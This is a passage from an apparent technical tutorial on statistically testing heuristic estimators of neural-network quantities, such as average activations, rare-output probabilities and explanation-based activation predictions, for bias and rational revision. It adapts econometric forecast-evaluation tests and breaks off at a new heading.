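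An estimator that reasons from structure very likely cannot always do strictly better than random sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) had conjectured in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that it could, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement. The counterexample does not contradict the weaker matching sampling principle, which only requires such an estimator to do as well as sampling.

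Even among random networks, some populations make a test of the average error uninformative. The networks in Wu and colleagues' experiments end with a weight matrix and no activation function. The matrix's random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, and reversing all their signs reverses the signs of both the true outputs and the estimates. The errors therefore average zero over random networks, and the estimates would always pass the test, even if those for every earlier layer were much too high. The contest leaves out this last matrix. The omission matters for a bias test, although Alignment Research Center says it makes essentially no difference to the problem. Without the matrix, the targets are averages of ReLU activations, which cannot be negative, so a tendency to overestimate them no longer cancels out of the average error.

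Testing all the layers together can also hide a bias, because it mixes exact estimates with biased ones. First-layer estimates are exact at K = 2 because the weighted sums there are Gaussian. pscamillo found that the best multiple was 1.000 in the first layer and fell steadily with depth to about 0.992. AIcrowd ranks entries on the final layer alone and reports the earlier layers separately to show where errors build up.

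A tester can divide the cases using any information that was already available to the estimator. One natural choice is m/s, which measures how far a neuron's weighted sum typically is from zero, where ReLU bends. According to one analysis in *A technique census of Phase 1*, about 97.5% of the error from this kind of approximation came from roughly 66 neurons per layer with m/s between −2 and 2. Testing these neurons separately is legitimate because the estimator had already calculated m and s.

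Dividing the cases by their true values is not legitimate, because it can make a rational estimator look biased. Suppose one token in a hundred has probability 10⁻⁵, the rest have practically zero, and an estimator cannot tell them apart. The rational estimate for every token is then 10⁻⁷. A tester who keeps only the tokens with true probabilities near 10⁻⁵ will find these estimates a hundred times too low. Wu and Hilton chose language-model tokens whose true probabilities fell in a fixed range. That is suitable for comparing the accuracy of different methods, but a bias test on the same tokens could reject a rational estimator.

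The cases should also be a random draw from the population they represent. The census also compared the 50 networks behind the contest's public leaderboard with 20,000 random resamples from the full published set. Only 0.19% of the resamples had an average error as low as theirs, so the 50 were probably easier than a random draw would be. AIcrowd's rules call for a final ranking on fresh networks that no contestant has seen, which also prevents anyone from tuning an estimator to the test cases. Outputs of the same network share most of their weights, so the 1,280 outputs of five width-256 networks should not be counted as 1,280 independent cases.

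The same choices arise for other targets. The table compares a neuron's average activation with two other targets: the probability of a rare output and a neuron's activation predicted from a verbal explanation.

| | Average activation | Probability of a rare output | Activation predicted from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimate** | Result of cumulant propagation at order K | Probability under an approximate distribution | Number predicted from the explanation and a text |
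| **Truth** | Average over a very large sample of inputs | Frequency in a very large sample of inputs | Activation measured in one run |
| **Case** | One neuron in one random network | One token, for a given model and input distribution | One neuron at one token of a text |
| **Revision** | Change when K rises | Change when the estimator gets another cumulant or more runs | Change when the explanation gains a statement |
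| **Not nested if** | A new method ignores the earlier estimates | The new estimate discards earlier runs | Someone rewrites the explanation from scratch |

### The probability of a rare output

A probability is also the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. Wu and colleagues used this to study low probability estimation, the problem of estimating probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. They replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, and compared several ways of estimating the threshold's average output.

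Gaussian extrapolation runs a sample of inputs, measures the mean and variance of the weighted sum, and calculates the chance that a Gaussian variable with that mean and variance exceeds 3. For mean 0 and variance 1, the answer is 0.00135. Cumulant extrapolation also measures the third-order cumulant, κ, and adds a correction. In this example, the leading part of the correction is

κ/6 · (3² − 1) · d(3) ≈ 0.0059κ.

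A slight skew of κ = 0.1 raises the estimate by 44%, to 0.00194. With κ = −0.3, the formula gives a negative probability. Small errors in the cumulants therefore matter much more for rare events than for averages.

If both extrapolation methods use the same runs, they are nested, because cumulant extrapolation uses the measured mean and variance and adds κ. Cumulant propagation at K = 3 calculates its cumulants from the weights alone. Moving to it from either extrapolation method discards the measurements, so that step is not nested unless the two results are combined.

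Wu and colleagues compared these methods on 205 random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the last of which used the threshold. Cumulant propagation at K = 3 used about as much computation as 5,695 runs. Sampling with that many runs does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower than 1/5,695, cumulant propagation still had a relative error of under 30%, and it remained the most accurate method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. Below 1/5,695, cumulant extrapolation came second and Gaussian extrapolation third. At the smallest probabilities, no method was much better than guessing zero.

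For a language model, a case is a particular token, and the target is the probability that the model produces it on a random input from a stated distribution. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods with access to the model's internals beat plain sampling there too, and that the researchers have since moved to simpler random networks. One possible ladder adds runs at each step and keeps the earlier ones, so it is nested. Plain sampling will still fail the revision test, because an estimate that is unusually high after the first thousand runs will tend to fall after the next thousand, which makes the revisions partly predictable. A rational estimator would allow for this by pulling noisy early estimates towards a typical value.

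For rare events, the tester also has to choose whether the estimator should target the probability or its logarithm. Suppose a token's probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸, given everything the estimator knows. The rational estimate of the probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, whose base-10 logarithm is −4.3, but the rational estimate of the logarithm is −6, halfway between −4 and −8. An estimator that is right on one scale will look badly biased on the other, so the tester has to ask for an estimate of the same quantity the test uses. If that quantity is the probability itself, tokens with probabilities near 10⁻⁵ will dominate the regression, and errors on those near 10⁻⁹ will hardly affect it.

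### Activations predicted from a verbal explanation

Researchers also explain neurons in ordinary language, for example "active on the names of cities". A language model can turn such an explanation into numbers by using it to predict activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. GPT-4 first receives five 64-token text excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with activations shown as whole numbers from 0 to 10 and negative values set to zero. It writes an explanation and then, given only that explanation, predicts the neuron's activations on new text. The model that makes the predictions is called the simulator.

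*NeuronScope* (2026) writes the predicted activation of neuron n on input x as âₙ(x | E), where E is the explanation. This has the same form as G(Y | Π), with the simulator as G and the explanation as Π. The true activation is unusually easy to obtain, since it takes only one run of the network.

The usual score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, which does not measure bias and can be high even when the errors are large and predictable. If every prediction equals twice the true activation plus 3, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the bias regression has slope ½ and intercept −1.5. Before running the regression, the tester has to express the predictions and the true activations in the same units. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which evaluates explanations of neurons in image models, the prediction for a simple explanation only measures whether the concept is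 present, so it can be correlated with the activation but is not an estimate of it.

The test result also depends on which number is used as the prediction. Suppose a simulator gives a 90% chance that the activation is 0 and a 10% chance that it is 10. Its most likely value is 0, but its estimate of the average is 1, and only the average should pass the bias regression. A more elaborate type of explanation in the same paper divides activations into ranges, describes the inputs for each range, and predicts the middle of the range. If most activations in a range lie near its lower end, the prediction is too high on average, so the errors are predictable even when the description is perfect.

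The choice of texts can also bias the test. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scores each explanation on five highly activating fragments and five random ones. Picking fragments for high activation selects cases by their true values. If a neuron has activation 10 on a tenth of the texts that mention cities and 0 on the rest, the rational prediction for any text that mentions a city is 1. On the most active fragments, this prediction is 9 too low. Random texts avoid this problem, although a rarely active neuron may require many of them. *Beyond Top Activations* uses an entire test set of 10,000 images.

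A researcher can build a nested ladder by adding one statement at a time and leaving the earlier ones unchanged: "active on city names", then "but only in addresses", then "and more strongly for capitals". The simulator and its prompt have to stay the same throughout, because changing either between rungs would mix the effect of that change with the effect of the new statement. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in explanation scores to choices in the evaluation pipeline.

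The bottom rung should be a prediction with no explanation, because a simulator may be able to predict activations from other clues. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies such shortcuts in the data that researchers use to score explanations. A language model also has general knowledge from its training, so the explanation is only part of its information set. When the explanation gets longer, the simulator may fail to use an earlier statement even though it is still in the prompt. The ladder is still nested in that case, and the resulting predictable revisions are evidence against the simulator and explanation together, rather than the explanation alone.

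## Testing for bias when the true value can be sampled

Some true values, such as the average activations in a small network, take little compute to approximate by running the network many times. A tester can then check an estimator's errors directly. The tester draws cases at random from the chosen population, records an estimate for each, and approximates each true value by running the network on inputs that played no part in the estimates. The tester then looks for patterns in the errors.

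### The average error

The simplest pattern is an average error other than zero. Write the error in each case as

Y − G = δ + ν,

where δ is the average error over the population and ν averages zero. To test whether δ is zero, the tester computes

t = ē / (s/√N),

where ē is the average error in a sample of N cases and s is the standard deviation of the errors. If δ is zero and the cases are independent, t falls outside the range from −2 to 2 in only about 5% of large samples.

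Economists know this as the Holden-Peel test. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 in the bias regression are sufficient for a forecast to be unbiased, but not necessary. If Y = α + βG + v, the average error is

δ = α − (1 − β)·E[G],

which is zero whenever α = (1 − β)·E[G]. For example, suppose the estimates average 10, the intercept is 5 and the slope is 0.5. When the estimate is 14, the truth averages 12, and when the estimate is 6, the truth averages 8. The errors of −2 and +2 cancel, so the estimator passes the test even though anyone who sees an estimate can predict the direction of its error.

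### The bias regression

The bias regression detects errors of this kind. Mincer and Zarnowitz regressed the truth on the forecast, rather than the reverse, because the forecast is available first and serves as the predictor. For the target 2c₁ + 3c₂, the estimate 3c₂ is sound, and regressing the truth on it gives a slope of 1. Regressing the estimate on the truth instead gives a slope of 9/13, or about 0.69, which a tester could mistake for bias.

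The main test is a joint one, of intercept 0 and slope 1 together. Let S₀ be the sum of squared errors of the estimates as they stand, and S₁ the sum that remains after fitting the best straight line. The test statistic is

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/2] / [S₁/(N − 2)].

A large F means that a straight-line correction would have removed more error than chance can explain. If the joint test rejects, Mincer and Zarnowitz recommend testing the average error and the slope separately. They also split the mean squared error into three parts:

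E[(Y − G)²] = δ² + (1 − β)²·Var(G) + Var(v).

The terms are the parts of the mean squared error due to the average error, to the wrong slope, and to whatever a straight line cannot correct. Their shares varied widely in forecasts of the American economy from 1953 to 1963. In one group's forecasts of consumer spending, the average error accounted for 76% of the mean squared error. In the same group's forecasts of spending on plant and equipment, it accounted for only 4%, and the slope, which was about 0.6, accounted for 44%. The plant and equipment forecasts passed a test of the average error alone.

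The table lists the main patterns and what they mean for estimates that vary between cases.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Intercept 0, slope 1 | No straight-line correction based on the estimate alone would help |
| Slope 1, intercept above 0 | Estimates are too low by the same amount everywhere |
| Intercept 0, slope 0.8 | The truth averages 80% of the estimate |
| Average error 0, slope between 0 and 1 | Estimates are too spread out: high ones are too high and low ones too low |
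| Average error 0, slope above 1 | Estimates are too close together: high ones are too low and low ones too high |
| Slope 0 | Differences between estimates do not help to predict the truth along a straight line |
| Slope below 0 | Higher estimates tend to go with lower true values |

### A neuron whose variance the explanation ignores

An exact example shows the regression at work. A ReLU neuron receives a weighted sum that follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. Its true average activation is

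mΦ(m) + d(m),

which is the ReLU formula from cumulant propagation with s = 1 and the same Φ and d. Wu and colleagues credit Frey and Hinton with publishing such formulas in 1999. Suppose that an explanation ignores the variance and treats the sum as always equal to m. Its estimate is then max(m, 0).

| m | Estimate | True average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
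| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.008 | 0.008 |

If these five cases are equally common, the average error is 0.117, and the regression line has intercept 0.163 and slope 0.922. The error is never negative because ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so sums below m lower the average activation by no more than sums above m raise it. The two amounts are equal if the sum never crosses zero. The error is largest at m = 0, where half of the sums are negative.

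Every estimate is too low, including the larger ones. The slope is 0.922, below 1, because the errors are larger, on average, where the estimate is 0. The tester therefore has to read the intercept and slope together, since the slope alone could suggest that the larger estimates are too high. Replacing each estimate G with 0.163 + 0.922G halves the mean squared error, from 0.035 to 0.017. It also makes the estimate for m = −2 much worse, because all three neurons with an estimate of 0 get the same corrected estimate, 0.163.

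Sample size matters even when every true value is exact. If the five neurons were a random sample from a larger population, t would be 1.6 and F 1.5, and neither test would reject at the 5% level. With fifty neurons in the same proportions, t would be 5.6 and F about 24, and both tests would reject easily.

### Adding information the estimator had

The bias regression needs only matched pairs of estimates and true values. Zarnowitz (1983), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, considered this an advantage, because an outsider rarely knows what information a forecaster had. He also called the regression a weak test, since forecasts can pass it and still be far from accurate. Researchers who study networks often do know what information went into an estimate. For a cumulant propagation estimate, the tester can look up the network's weights, the input distribution and every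 intermediate value.

A stronger test adds some of this information to the regression:

Y = α + βG + γX + v.

The joint hypothesis is now α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2023) explains that a forecast that passes the basic regression but fails this one has left out useful information in X. The paper's tests are for forecasts of quantiles, such as the loss that an investment will exceed on only 1% of days. An explanation could likewise estimate the level that an activation exceeds on 1% of inputs. The tester would then need a quantile regression, but would still look for intercept 0 and slope 1.

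In the ReLU example, the explanation had already used m. Let X be 1 when m = 0 and 0 otherwise. Adding X to the regression gives an intercept of 0.056, a slope of 0.986 and a coefficient of 0.343 on X, and reduces the mean squared error from 0.017 to 0.001. Almost all the error that remained after the straight-line correction was therefore predictable from m.

A neuron's weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, is another natural choice. In a network's first layer, with independent standard normal inputs, every weighted sum has mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the weight norm. If an explanation ignores variance, its estimate is 0 for every neuron, while the true average is 0.399 times the norm. The estimates do not vary, so the basic regression has no slope to test. Regressing the error on the norm gives a coefficient of 0.399 and leaves no residual error.

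Errors may also depend on the layer, as pscamillo found in the contest networks. To capture a proportional bias that grows with depth, X should be the layer number multiplied by the estimate. The layer number alone would capture only an overestimate that grows by a fixed amount per layer.

Adding a cruder estimate of the same target to the regression can show whether the estimator has moved too far from that cruder estimate. In the tiny network of the previous section, the K = 2 estimate for the difference neuron overshot the truth. If such overshooting were typical, a regression of the true value on both estimates would give K = 1 a positive coefficient and K = 2 a coefficient below 1, so the best prediction would be a weighted average of the two. A negative coefficient on the cruder estimate would suggest that the estimator had not moved far enough.

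A test for bias can use past errors to predict later ones only if the estimator had access to those past errors. Zarnowitz applied this rule to 79 professional forecasters, testing for patterns only in errors that each person could have seen when making the next forecast. Similarly, errors measured in a network's early layers can be used as evidence against an estimate for a later layer only if the estimator had received those measurements.

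### An application to inflation forecasts

Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, used all three kinds of test on the bank's forecasts from 1999 to 2024. They suspected that the forecasts stayed too close to the bank's official inflation target, so they also tested the average error separately for forecasts made when inflation was above the target and when it was not. The table gives their results for two forecast horizons. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the forecasts were sound.

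| Test | Three quarters ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | −0.30 (p = 0.52) | 0.13 (p = 0.76) |
| Bias regression | Intercept 0.52, slope 0.63 (p = 0.13) | Intercept 1.56, slope 0.42 (p < 0.005) |
| Average errors above and below target | p < 0.005 | p = 0.68 |

The forecasts for four quarters ahead were nearly right on average but failed the bias regression. According to the fitted line, inflation averaged about 2.8% after a forecast of 3%, and 2.4% after a forecast of 2%. The forecasts for three quarters ahead passed both basic tests and failed only when Seong and Lee took the target into account. They tended to be too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above, so the errors partly cancelled.

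Comparing inflation with the target is fair because the bank knew both numbers when it made each forecast. Seong and Lee criticize tests that separate recessions from other periods using official recession dates, because statisticians settle those dates only afterwards. Their own evidence is limited by the small number of forecasts. They had 25 for three quarters ahead, only ten of them made when inflation was above the target, and the usual formulas for p-values can be unreliable in such small samples.

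### Noise in the sampled truth

A sampled truth differs from the real one by some noise η, so the tester observes T = Y + η. Suppose that η averages zero and is independent of the estimate. Then

Cov(T, G) = Cov(Y, G) + Cov(η, G) = Cov(Y, G),

so the noise does not change the slope on average, or the intercept. It does make both less precise. With N independent cases, the standard error of the slope is approximately

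√(Var(v) + Var(η)) / √(N·Var(G)).

Suppose the true slope is 0.8, the estimates have variance 1, the residual v has standard deviation 0.5, the result of a single run has standard deviation 20, and the tester has 200 cases. The table shows how the number of runs used for each sampled truth affects the test of whether the slope is 1.

| Runs per case | Standard deviation of the noise | Standard error of the slope | Typical t |
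|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.146 | −1.4 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.050 | −4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.038 | −5.3 |
| Exact truth | 0 | 0.035 | −5.7 |

The test would almost never miss this bias if the true values were known exactly, but it would miss it more than 70% of the time if each true value were estimated from 100 runs. A pass therefore means little unless the tester also reports how noisy those estimates were.

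Economists face the same problem with volatility, which is how strongly a price tends to fluctuate. They can't observe a day's volatility directly, but the square of the day's return is an unbiased, very noisy measure of it, much like a sampled truth from a single run. Adding up the squared returns from shorter intervals within the day gives a more precise measure. *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts* (Patton and Sheppard, 2007) reports simulations in which the bias regression had about as much power with 100 days of 13 returns each as with 1,000 days of one return each.

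Noise can also make a good estimator look useless. Researchers often judge forecasts by R², the share of the variation in the truth that the regression explains. In *Answering the Skeptics*, Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) compared a standard model's volatility forecasts for two exchange rates with squared daily returns, a noisy measure of volatility, and found R² values of only 0.047 and 0.026. When they measured volatility from five-minute returns instead, the same kind of model explained about half of the variation. In the example above, the same estimates have an R² of 0.72 against the exact true values and 0.13 against values sampled with 100 runs per case.

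If the tester knows how large the noise is, R² is easy to correct. Andersen, Bollerslev and Meddahi (2005), in *Correcting the Errors*, multiply R² by the variance of the measured truth, then divide by the difference between that variance and the variance of the noise. This raised R² by up to 40% in their data. For a network, the tester can estimate the noise from the spread of the individual runs. In the example, the variances are 4.89 and 4, so the correction multiplies 0.13 by 4.89/0.89 and recovers 0.72. The correction does not make the slope more precise, so it cannot replace further runs or cases.

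The noise usually varies from case to case, which can cause false rejections. In Patton and Sheppard's simulations with 100 days and one return per day, a test meant to reject perfect forecasts 5% of the time rejected them 23% of the time, even with standard errors designed for unequal noise. Giving less weight to the noisier days lowered the rate to 11%. With 13 returns per day, the rates were 9% without this weighting and 7% with it.

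When an output is rare, the variance of its sampled frequency is close to its probability divided by the number of runs. If this noise is the main source of scatter, the tester can equalize it by dividing every term in the regression, including the constant, by the square root of the estimate.

Taking logarithms to keep a few large values from dominating is risky when the true value is measured with noise, because the logarithm of an unbiased measurement is generally a biased measurement of the true value's logarithm. Patton and Sheppard show that when returns follow a normal distribution, regressing the logarithm of the squared return on the logarithm of a perfect forecast gives an intercept of about −1.27, so with enough data the test is almost certain to reject the perfect forecast.

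Rare outputs add a further difficulty, because a frequency of zero has no logarithm. If a tester expects four occurrences of a token and drops any case with none, the natural logarithm of the frequency is about 0.11 too low on average. With one expected occurrence, it is about 0.35 too high, because every remaining case has at least the expected number of occurrences. With 100 expected occurrences, the bias is only about −0.005.

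### Noise in the estimate, and shared samples

Noise in the estimate does change the slope. If the recorded estimate is G plus independent noise ζ, the slope becomes

β · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ζ)).

Andersen and Bollerslev point out this downward bias in tests of volatility models, whose forecasts depend on imprecisely estimated parameters. If G is rational and has variance 1, noise with variance 0.25 lowers the slope from 1 to 0.8.

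Whether the resulting rejection is a mistake depends on the source of the noise. If the estimator averages a small number of runs, its estimates are noisy and the rejection is correct. But if the estimator is defined as a language model's average prediction over many attempts, and the tester records only one attempt, then the tester has added the noise. In that case the rejection is not evidence against the estimator as defined, and averaging more attempts would fix the problem.

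Using the same runs for the estimate and the truth can hide a fault in the estimator. Suppose the true averages of a set of neurons have variance 1, and an estimator averages a few runs for each neuron, which adds noise with variance 0.25. If the truth is computed from fresh runs, the slope is 0.8. If it is computed from the same runs, it equals the estimate, so the slope is 1 and every error is zero. If it is computed from four times as many runs, including the original ones, the slope is 0.85, which still understates the problem.

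Sharing runs can also make a perfect estimator fail the test. Suppose G is exactly right and the tester adds a predictor X, a cruder estimate obtained by averaging some runs. If the sampled truth comes from those same runs, it equals X in every case, so the regression gives X a coefficient of 1 and G a coefficient of 0. Cumulant propagation uses no runs, so its estimates cannot share any with the sampled truth, but a predictor that the tester adds still can.

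A shared baseline causes similar problems when the target is a change. Suppose a tester wants to know how much editing a network changes each neuron's average activation, and measures the averages before the edit with a small sample. Suppose also that the true slope is 0.6, and that the predicted changes and the baseline's noise each have variance 1. Subtracting the noisy baseline from both the estimate and the truth raises the slope to 0.8, while using it only in the predicted change lowers the slope to 0.3.

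Mincer and Zarnowitz found this downward bias in forecasts of economic growth, because forecasters had to start from preliminary figures that contained errors. For one set of forecasts of gross national product, the slope was 0.95 for the level and 0.68 for the change. They attribute such gaps largely to forecasters not making full use of past values, and partly to those errors in the preliminary figures.

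Estimating the true value from fresh runs makes its sampling noise independent of the heuristic estimates. But if the tester uses the same fresh batch of inputs for every neuron in a network, the neurons' sampling errors will still be correlated, and the standard errors have to account for that.

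## Testing revisions when no true value is available

When sampling a true value would take too many runs, a tester can still check how the estimates change from one rung of a ladder to the next. If the estimates are rational, the information available to the estimator at one rung does not predict the direction of the next change.

### What the martingale property implies

Take a ladder of four estimates of the same target, G₀, G₁, G₂ and G₃, from the crudest to the finest. The revisions are D₁ = G₁ − G₀, D₂ = G₂ − G₁ and D₃ = G₃ − G₂. Let H₁ be the information set behind G₁. By the martingale property, the expected value of G₂ given H₁ is G₁, so

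E[D₂ | H₁] = 0.

Averaging over all cases gives E[D₂] = 0, so the revisions have mean zero. Now let X be any number the estimator already had at that rung. Given H₁, X is fixed, so

E[D₂·X | H₁] = X · E[D₂ | H₁] = 0,

and E[D₂·X] = 0 over all cases. Since H₁ contains both G₀ and G₁, the tester can set X = G₁ or X = D₁. The revision is therefore uncorrelated with the earlier estimate and with the earlier revision.

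These results hold for any heuristic estimator that satisfies 1-accuracy and self-accuracy, even if it is not a conditional mean. Self-accuracy gives E[D₂·G₁] = 0 and E[D₂·G₀] = 0, and subtracting one from the other gives E[D₂·D₁] = 0.

### Regressing revisions on earlier revisions

A forecaster's full information set is usually too large to test. Nordhaus therefore limited it to the forecaster's own past forecasts and called the resulting property weak efficiency. Both revisions and errors should then be uncorrelated with past revisions. Dovern and Weisser (2008), in *Are They Really Rational?*, use the following version of the test:

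D₂ = a + b·D₁ + u,

where u is the part of D₂ that the line leaves unexplained. Weak efficiency requires b = 0, and the mean-zero property requires a = 0 as well. The test does not involve the true value.

A positive b means an upward revision tends to be followed by another, which is a sign of underreaction. Suppose an estimator in the digit sum example moves only 80% of the way from its old estimate to the correct new one. If the first proof reveals a 9, the correct estimate rises by 4.5, from 90 to 94.5, but the estimator raises its own by only 3.6. On average, the next digit leaves the correct estimate unchanged, and the estimator closes 80% of the remaining gap of 0.9, raising its estimate by another 0.72. This is 0.2 times the first revision, so b = 0.2.

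A negative b is a sign of overreaction. If the estimator moves 125% of the way, it raises its estimate by 5.625 after the 9, which is 1.125 too much, and then lowers it by about 1.406 on average. This gives b = −0.25. In general, an estimator that moves a share s of the way each time has b = 1 − s.

A similar regression uses the error that remains after a revision:

Y − G₁ = a + b·D₁ + u.

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) made this test popular in economics. The test needs the true value, Y, but replacing Y with the next estimate, G₂, turns it into Nordhaus's regression. In the digit example, the slopes from the two tests have the same sign but different sizes.

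| Share of the correct change made | Slope of next revision on last revision | Slope of remaining error on last revision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 125% | −0.25 | −0.2 |

Real forecasters fail the test with both negative and positive slopes. Dovern and Weisser studied monthly forecasts for the G7 countries from 1991 to 2005. Most individual forecasts of inflation, industrial production and consumption passed, and most of those that failed had negative slopes. Forecasts of economic growth failed more often, usually with positive slopes. One possible cause they discuss is that clients may distrust a forecaster who changes course frequently, which gives the forecaster a reason to spread a large revision over several months. Tuning an explanation's estimator to give similar answers at neighbouring rungs would produce the same pattern.

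Averaging several estimators' estimates can also produce a positive slope, even if each estimator is rational. Suppose the target is c₁ + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and average zero. One estimator learns c₁ first and c₂ second, and another learns them in the opposite order. Each estimator's two revisions are uncorrelated. But the average of their estimates moves from 0 to (c₁ + c₂)/2 and then to c₁ + c₂, so its two revisions are identical and b = 1. A tester should therefore run the regression separately for each estimator. The same effect may help to explain why *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) found that individual forecasters typically overreact while their average forecast underreacts.

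Pooling different kinds of cases is risky too. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Frydman and Tabor regressed errors in American inflation forecasts on forecast revisions. The slope was 1.117 in the 1970s (standard error 0.595) and 0.072 from 1980 to 2019 (standard error 0.139). The slope for the whole period was significantly positive, mainly because of the 1970s. A slope pooled over shallow and deep networks could likewise come almost entirely from the deep ones.

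A reliable negative slope can appear even if the estimator did not overreact to the latest argument. *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement* (Clements, 2022) reports an objection by the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer, who found that the level of the current forecast, rather than the latest revision, predicted the error. High estimates have often just risen, so the slope in a regression on the revision alone can reflect the effect of the level. Including both G₁ and D₁ as predictors separates the two effects.

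### Variances and covariances along the ladder

Patton and Timmermann derived further conditions that involve the whole sequence of forecasts. Since G₁ = G₀ + D₁ and the two parts are uncorrelated, Var(G₁) = Var(G₀) + Var(D₁). The same holds at every rung, so

Var(G₀) ≤ Var(G₁) ≤ Var(G₂) ≤ Var(G₃),

where the variance is taken over cases. An estimator that knows little about what distinguishes one neuron from another should give them similar estimates. As it learns more, its estimates should spread out. For the same reason, the covariance of any two estimates equals the variance of the cruder one, for example

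Cov(G₀, G₃) = Var(G₀).

The five ReLU neurons from the previous section, with m from −2 to 2, illustrate both conditions. If the first rung ignores the variance of the weighted sum and the second uses the full ReLU formula, the variance of the estimates falls from 0.64 to 0.56, when it should rise. The covariance of the two estimates is 0.59, when it should be 0.64. A tester who has only the two columns of estimates can therefore see that something is wrong.

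Two more conditions concern distances. With the true value, the mean squared error should never rise along the ladder. Without it, the finest estimate can take the place of the target:

E[(G₃ − G₀)²] ≥ E[(G₃ − G₁)²] ≥ E[(G₃ − G₂)²].

There is also a limit on how large the revisions can be:

Var(D₁) ≤ 2·Cov(Y, D₁),

again with G₃ in place of Y if necessary. If G₀ is uncorrelated with D₁ and the revisions average zero, a revision that breaks this limit leaves the estimate further from the target, on average, than before. For a rational estimator, the covariance equals Var(D₁), so the limit leaves a margin of a factor of two.

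To test whether the variance rises between two rungs, the tester can calculate G₁² − G₀² in each case and check whether the average is significantly below zero. The tester can compare mean squares instead of variances because rational estimates have the same mean at every rung. Patton and Timmermann test all the inequalities of one kind jointly. They also show that the inequalities hold for averages over cases with different distributions, as long as each case has the same target at every rung. A tester can therefore pool networks of different widths, but should not compare the crude estimates for one set of networks with the fine estimates for another.

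These conditions can expose a faulty model even when the forecaster applies it consistently. Patton and Timmermann describe a series in which each value depends weakly on the previous value, with weight 0.1, and strongly on the value before that, with weight 0.8. A forecaster mistakenly assumes that only the previous value matters. The mean squared revision from the two-step to the one-step forecast is 0.19 times the variance of the series, but from the three-step to the one-step forecast it is only 0.16 times the variance. The mean squared revision should be larger over the longer interval, so the mistake can be detected from the forecasts alone. An explanation that leaves out an important connection between layers might similarly produce revisions that are too large at one rung and too small at another.

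The bounds also catch a fault that Nordhaus's regression misses. Suppose the true averages of a set of neurons have variance 1, and an estimator takes the average of 1,000 runs, then 2,000, then 4,000, keeping the earlier runs each time. Let the sampling noise have variance 1 after 1,000 runs, and so 0.5 and 0.25 at the later rungs. The estimates then have variances 2, 1.5 and 1.25, which fall instead of rising. But the two revisions are uncorrelated, because the covariance of two running averages equals the variance of the longer one:

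Cov(D₂, D₁) = 1.25 − 1.25 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 0.

Regressing the first revision on the first estimate does reveal the problem, with a slope of −0.25.

Patton and Timmermann prove that the bounds and the bias regression can each detect faults that the other misses. Suppose the rational estimates have mean 0 and variances 1 and 1.5 at two rungs. An estimator reports the first one correctly but halves the second and adds independent noise with variance 0.375. Its second estimate then has variance 0.75 and covariance 0.75 with the truth, so the bias regression has intercept 0 and slope 1 at both rungs. The bounds detect the fault because the variance falls from 1 to 0.75. If the estimator instead halves both rational estimates, the variances still rise, but the bias regression detects the fault because its slope is 2.

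### One regression for the whole ladder

Running a separate bias regression at each rung means running many tests. Patton and Timmermann propose a single regression of the target on the crudest estimate and all the later revisions:

Y = α + β₀G₀ + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + β₃D₃ + v.

A rational ladder has α = 0 and every β equal to 1. The right-hand side then adds up to G₃, the finest estimate, so combining it with the other estimates would not improve it. Regressing Y on the four estimates is equivalent and should give a coefficient of 1 on G₃ and 0 on the rest.

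The version without the true value uses G₃ as the target and leaves out the last revision:

G₃ = α + β₀G₀ + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + v.

Including D₃ would make the two sides identical, leaving nothing to test. The coefficients should again be 0 and 1. A coefficient above 1 on a revision means the estimator revised too little at that rung, and a coefficient below 1 means it revised too much. For an estimator that makes 80% of each correct change, the coefficient on D₂ is 1.2. If G₀ is the same in every case, the tester should leave it out as a predictor and regress G₃ − G₀ on the revisions.

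If G₃ is rational, using it instead of a sampled truth reduces the scatter around the line. A sampled truth contains sampling noise and the part of the target that no rung has yet explained, while a rational G₃ contains neither. However, the comparison cannot reveal an error shared by every rung, including G₃.

Patton and Timmermann applied their tests to the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts for 79 quarters between 1981 and 2000, made as many as five quarters ahead. Conventional bias regressions often failed to reject rationality. The regression that used the shortest-horizon forecast as the target strongly rejected it for economic growth, whose official figures contain large measurement errors. For one measure of inflation, the variance of the forecasts was higher at longer horizons, when it should have been lower.

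### Probabilities: movement and uncertainty

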